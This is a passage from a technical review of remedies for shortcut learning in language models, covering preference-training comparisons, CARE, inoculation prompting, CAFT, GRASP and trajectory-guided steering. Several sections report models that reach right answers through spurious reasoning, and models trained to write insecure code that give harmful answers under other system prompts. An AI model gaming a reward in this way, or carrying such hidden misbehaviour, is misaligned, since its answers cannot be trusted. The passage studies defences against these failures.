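where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before this training, β is a constant and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answers contain a date and the rejected ones do not, the model can lower this loss just by favouring dates.

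Shuieh and colleagues planted nine such patterns in training data for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each pattern affected either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. The table shows average accuracy at 10 per cent and then at 90 per cent, on test questions more varied than the training data:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right solutions contain certain common words | 55 → 57 | 78 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
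| Maths: every answer lies between 1 and 5 | 54 → 64 | 79 → 78 | 80 → 75 |
| Documents: right answers contain certain words | 47 → 47 | 31 → 31 | 31 → 31 |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 40 → 42 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| Documents: the answer is never near the start of the passage | 44 → 32 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 29 |
| Documents: the preferred reply is always "no answer" | 47 → 11 | 31 → 28 | 31 → 20 |
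| Instructions: use a tiny vocabulary | 39 → 33 | 40 → 37 | 38 → 40 |
| Instructions: limit sentence length and end with a set word | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Instructions: avoid one word and end with another | 0 → 0 | 12 → 13 | 0 → 1 |

SFT scored highest on most of the document questions, but DPO and KTO scored much higher than SFT in maths. On two of the instruction tasks, all the scores were too low to compare the methods usefully.

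However, a method can score well without resisting the cue. SFT's lead on document questions vanished when 90 per cent of the preferred replies were "no answer", and the largest model then got only 7 per cent right. In maths, SFT was already far behind when the pattern affected 10 per cent of the examples, and it did better at 90 per cent. The maths results suggest some weakness in the training other than the greater susceptibility to shortcuts that Shuieh and colleagues propose.

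DPO was the most stable method, never losing more than about 3 points, but this may be because it changed the models less. SFT made three passes through the data to DPO's one, and its *learning rate* (the size of each training step) was nearly seven times as high. DPO's scores on document questions stayed close to 30 per cent almost regardless of the pattern, as expected if the training had little effect. A fairer comparison would match the methods by how much they improved the models on clean data.

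### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and answer, and training raises the probability of responses that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a right answer reached by a shortcut earns as much as one reached by sound reasoning. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to prevent this in a medical model with 7 billion parameters. Their method rewards a response only if it meets three conditions:

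- The final answer is right.
- The response is neither too predictable nor too improbable, judged by its average loss per token compared with recent responses.
- The model reaches the same answer when it sees only its reasoning, without the original question.

The method also stores successful responses and trains on them again, giving more weight to the harder ones.

To test for shortcuts, Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant symptoms and other noise to questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They report how much performance dropped as a percentage, without stating whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. The last two columns show what each reading would imply, taking the models' normal MedQA scores as the starting point:

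| Training | Normal accuracy | Reported drop | Accuracy left, if points | Accuracy left, if a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 73.5% | 13.3% | 60.2% | 63.7% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | 73.8% | 15.3% | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| CARE | 75.0% | 3.8% | 71.2% | 72.2% |

CARE is clearly the most robust on either reading. The difference between the other two is small, so it is weak evidence that rewarding final answers makes a model rely more on shortcuts. If some of the added symptoms were relevant to the diagnosis, part of each drop would reflect reasonable changes of answer.

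Three human experts reviewed the reasoning for 500 questions that both reinforcement-trained models had answered correctly. They judged 86.2 per cent of CARE's explanations valid and concluded that 45 per cent of the explanations from the model rewarded only on final answers relied on spurious correlations.

The third condition checks that the reasoning leads to the answer, but not that it is medically sound. Reasoning such as "the patient has asthma, so the risk of death is low" would pass whenever it matched the recorded outcome. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the check removes shortcuts from training, but the proof assumes that a shortcut's reasoning would not be enough to recover the answer. Removing the check lowered average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks only slightly, from 65.4 to 64.6 per cent. The published noise test compares only the complete methods, so it does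 not show how much of CARE's robustness comes from this check.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer who knows the cue can also describe it to the model during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They chose training reviews so that those mentioning ambience were always rated 3 or 4 and the rest 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this link in the test data, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly.

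Every training prompt for the inoculated models contained an instruction such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The test prompts left it out. The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the planted cue. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test prompt that discouraged use of the cue. Instructions that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

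The training data contained no minority examples, so nothing in them marked ambience as the wrong feature to use. The instruction supplied that information. It also made the model favour reviews about ambience from the start, which left training with less reason to change the model's usual behaviour. Wichers and colleagues express this idea as

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level with the instruction before training),

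where "level" is how strongly the unwanted behaviour appears and k measures how far the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 100 the model starts at 10, the instruction raises it to 80, and the data call for 90. If k is 1, training with the instruction takes the model's ordinary behaviour from 10 to 20, while training without it would take it to 90.

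The formula also implies that a developer can compare instructions before training and choose the one that brings out the behaviour most strongly. In the restaurant experiment, how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before training had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it worked. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests.

Inoculation requires the developer to know the cue in advance, and small changes in the prompt's wording can affect how well it works. In a related experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". When a test prompt included an instruction to use the cue, the inoculated restaurant model relied on the cue more than a model trained without inoculation did.

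The unwanted behaviour may also return under other system prompts (standing instructions to the model). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code while its training prompts called it "a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that this kind of prompt reduced harmful answers in standard tests, but the harmful answers came back under various other system prompts, including harmless ones. The experiment concerned a trait of the model's answers rather than a cue in its input, but it is a good reason to test inoculated models with many different prompts.

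### Concept ablation and blocked updates

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. A developer finds a direction in the model's activations (its internal values) that corresponds to an unwanted concept, and removes the component along that direction during fine-tuning, so the model must learn the task without using the concept.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this removes too much, because a pretrained model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP (described in the section on training), leaves the concept in place and only blocks weight changes along the largest direction from a first fine-tuning run, so it needs no labelled examples.

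Both methods have results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. The aim was for it to learn that narrow task without giving harmful answers elsewhere:

| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Insecure code in the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, first way of finding the concept | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, second way of finding the concept | 2.4% | 87.3% |
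| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP's advantage on the coding task depends on the third pass, since after two it had learned the task about as well as the CAFT models. The effect of blocking one direction can also weaken with further training. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the direction, harmful answers fell to 0.6 per cent after one pass but rose to 3.3 per cent after two. They suggest that the model had come to represent the same trait in another way.

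The experiment with right-leaning financial advice shows another drawback. On a scale of 0 to 5, the model's financial answers scored 0.99 for substance with GRASP, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 before any fine-tuning on the Reddit posts. It might have been better not to fine-tune that model on the posts at all.

### Trajectory-Guided Steering

Hospitals often cannot retrain a model or collect examples of a suspected cue. Trajectory-Guided Steering, which Sakib and colleagues developed in 2026, changes a model's answers while leaving its weights alone. It reads how strongly each layer of the model favours "yes" or "no" and compares an early layer with the last one:

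| Pattern across the layers | Correction |
|---|---|
| Both layers favour the same answer, and the preference grows clearly | Push towards that answer |
| Both favour "yes", but the preference hardly grows | Push towards "no" |
| The layers disagree, or both favour "no" with little growth | None |

The push is proportional to the early preference. The method applies the push to the final scores for "yes" and "no", and so uses the model's activations without altering them.

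On the discharge summaries from the section on clinical notes, Trajectory-Guided Steering corrected 17.7 per cent of Llama 3.1's errors and made 1.3 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Because errors were much rarer than correct answers, the net gain was 201 out of about 17,200 answers, or 1.2 percentage points. On a subset of these summaries, two methods that add a learned correction to the activations had net gains of 3 and 19 answers, compared with 146 for Trajectory-Guided Steering.

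The gain in consistency was larger. Changing the patient's stated gender altered 21.5 per cent of the answers, down from 25.1 per cent. For high blood pressure, the share fell from 53.5 to 38.0 per cent, but for two of the 16 diseases it rose by more than 3 percentage points.

The method receives no information about gender, so the improvement could have been a side effect of correcting easy errors. To test this, Sakib and colleagues compared their method with pushing every wrong answer equally hard towards the right one. Their method corrected 19.8 per cent of the errors that depended on the stated gender, but only 4.9 per cent of the others. The equal push corrected 13.7 and 14.8 per cent respectively. Errors that depended on gender were therefore no easier to correct, so the method does seem to target them.

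The correction also helped with the notes on drug use. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7 per cent of the model's answers before the correction and 16.8 per cent after it. The correction fixed 78.9 per cent of the errors on these notes and made 2.7 per cent of the correct answers wrong.

However, the strength of the push that was best for the discharge summaries would have made the drug-use answers slightly worse overall. A hospital would therefore need some labelled notes to choose the strength, though it would not need to know what the cue is. The method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, and the tests covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

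### Disagreement among benchmarks

Most of these studies tested their remedies on different tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that even standard benchmarks rank methods differently. In published results for 22 methods, deep feature reweighting had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, but was second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

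Bell and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark must meet three requirements. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different remedies must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they calculated

K = log (probability of the right answers under a reweighted model / probability of the right answers under an ordinary model),

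using only the worst group. A high K means that the model does much better on that group when training discourages the use of the cue. If K is near zero or negative, something other than the cue probably makes the task hard.

MNLI, which Bell's group calls MultiNLI, had a K of −0.15 and failed the third requirement. This casts some doubt on the MNLI results in *UNMASK*. But MNLI's failure seems to rest on comparisons between text and image benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues note elsewhere that K values from different kinds of model are not comparable. The only other text benchmark in the study was CivilComments, a collection of online comments, with a K of 1.00. GroupDRO, which keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss, did best on both.

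For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and choosing the method that did best on the most similar benchmark. This beat the method with the best overall average in six of eight trials, but the gains were at most about 2 points and one of the losses was nearly 4, so the average improvement was only about 0.3 points. All eight trials used images, so the advice is untested for language models. Calculating K also requires labels for the cue.

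Later work has not explained why benchmarks rank the remedies so differently. The results in *UNMASK* suggest that a ranking may not even hold between similar models on the same benchmark, since deep feature reweighting lowered BERT's score by 24 points and RoBERTa's by less than one. CHORD, a method from November 2026 described in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, doesn't need labels for the cue. It uses several sources of information to propose ways of dividing examples that share an answer, then tests whether each division matters to the model. It improved worst-group accuracy on benchmarks of images, language, speech and medical scans, which is encouraging for developers who don't know which cue to look for.
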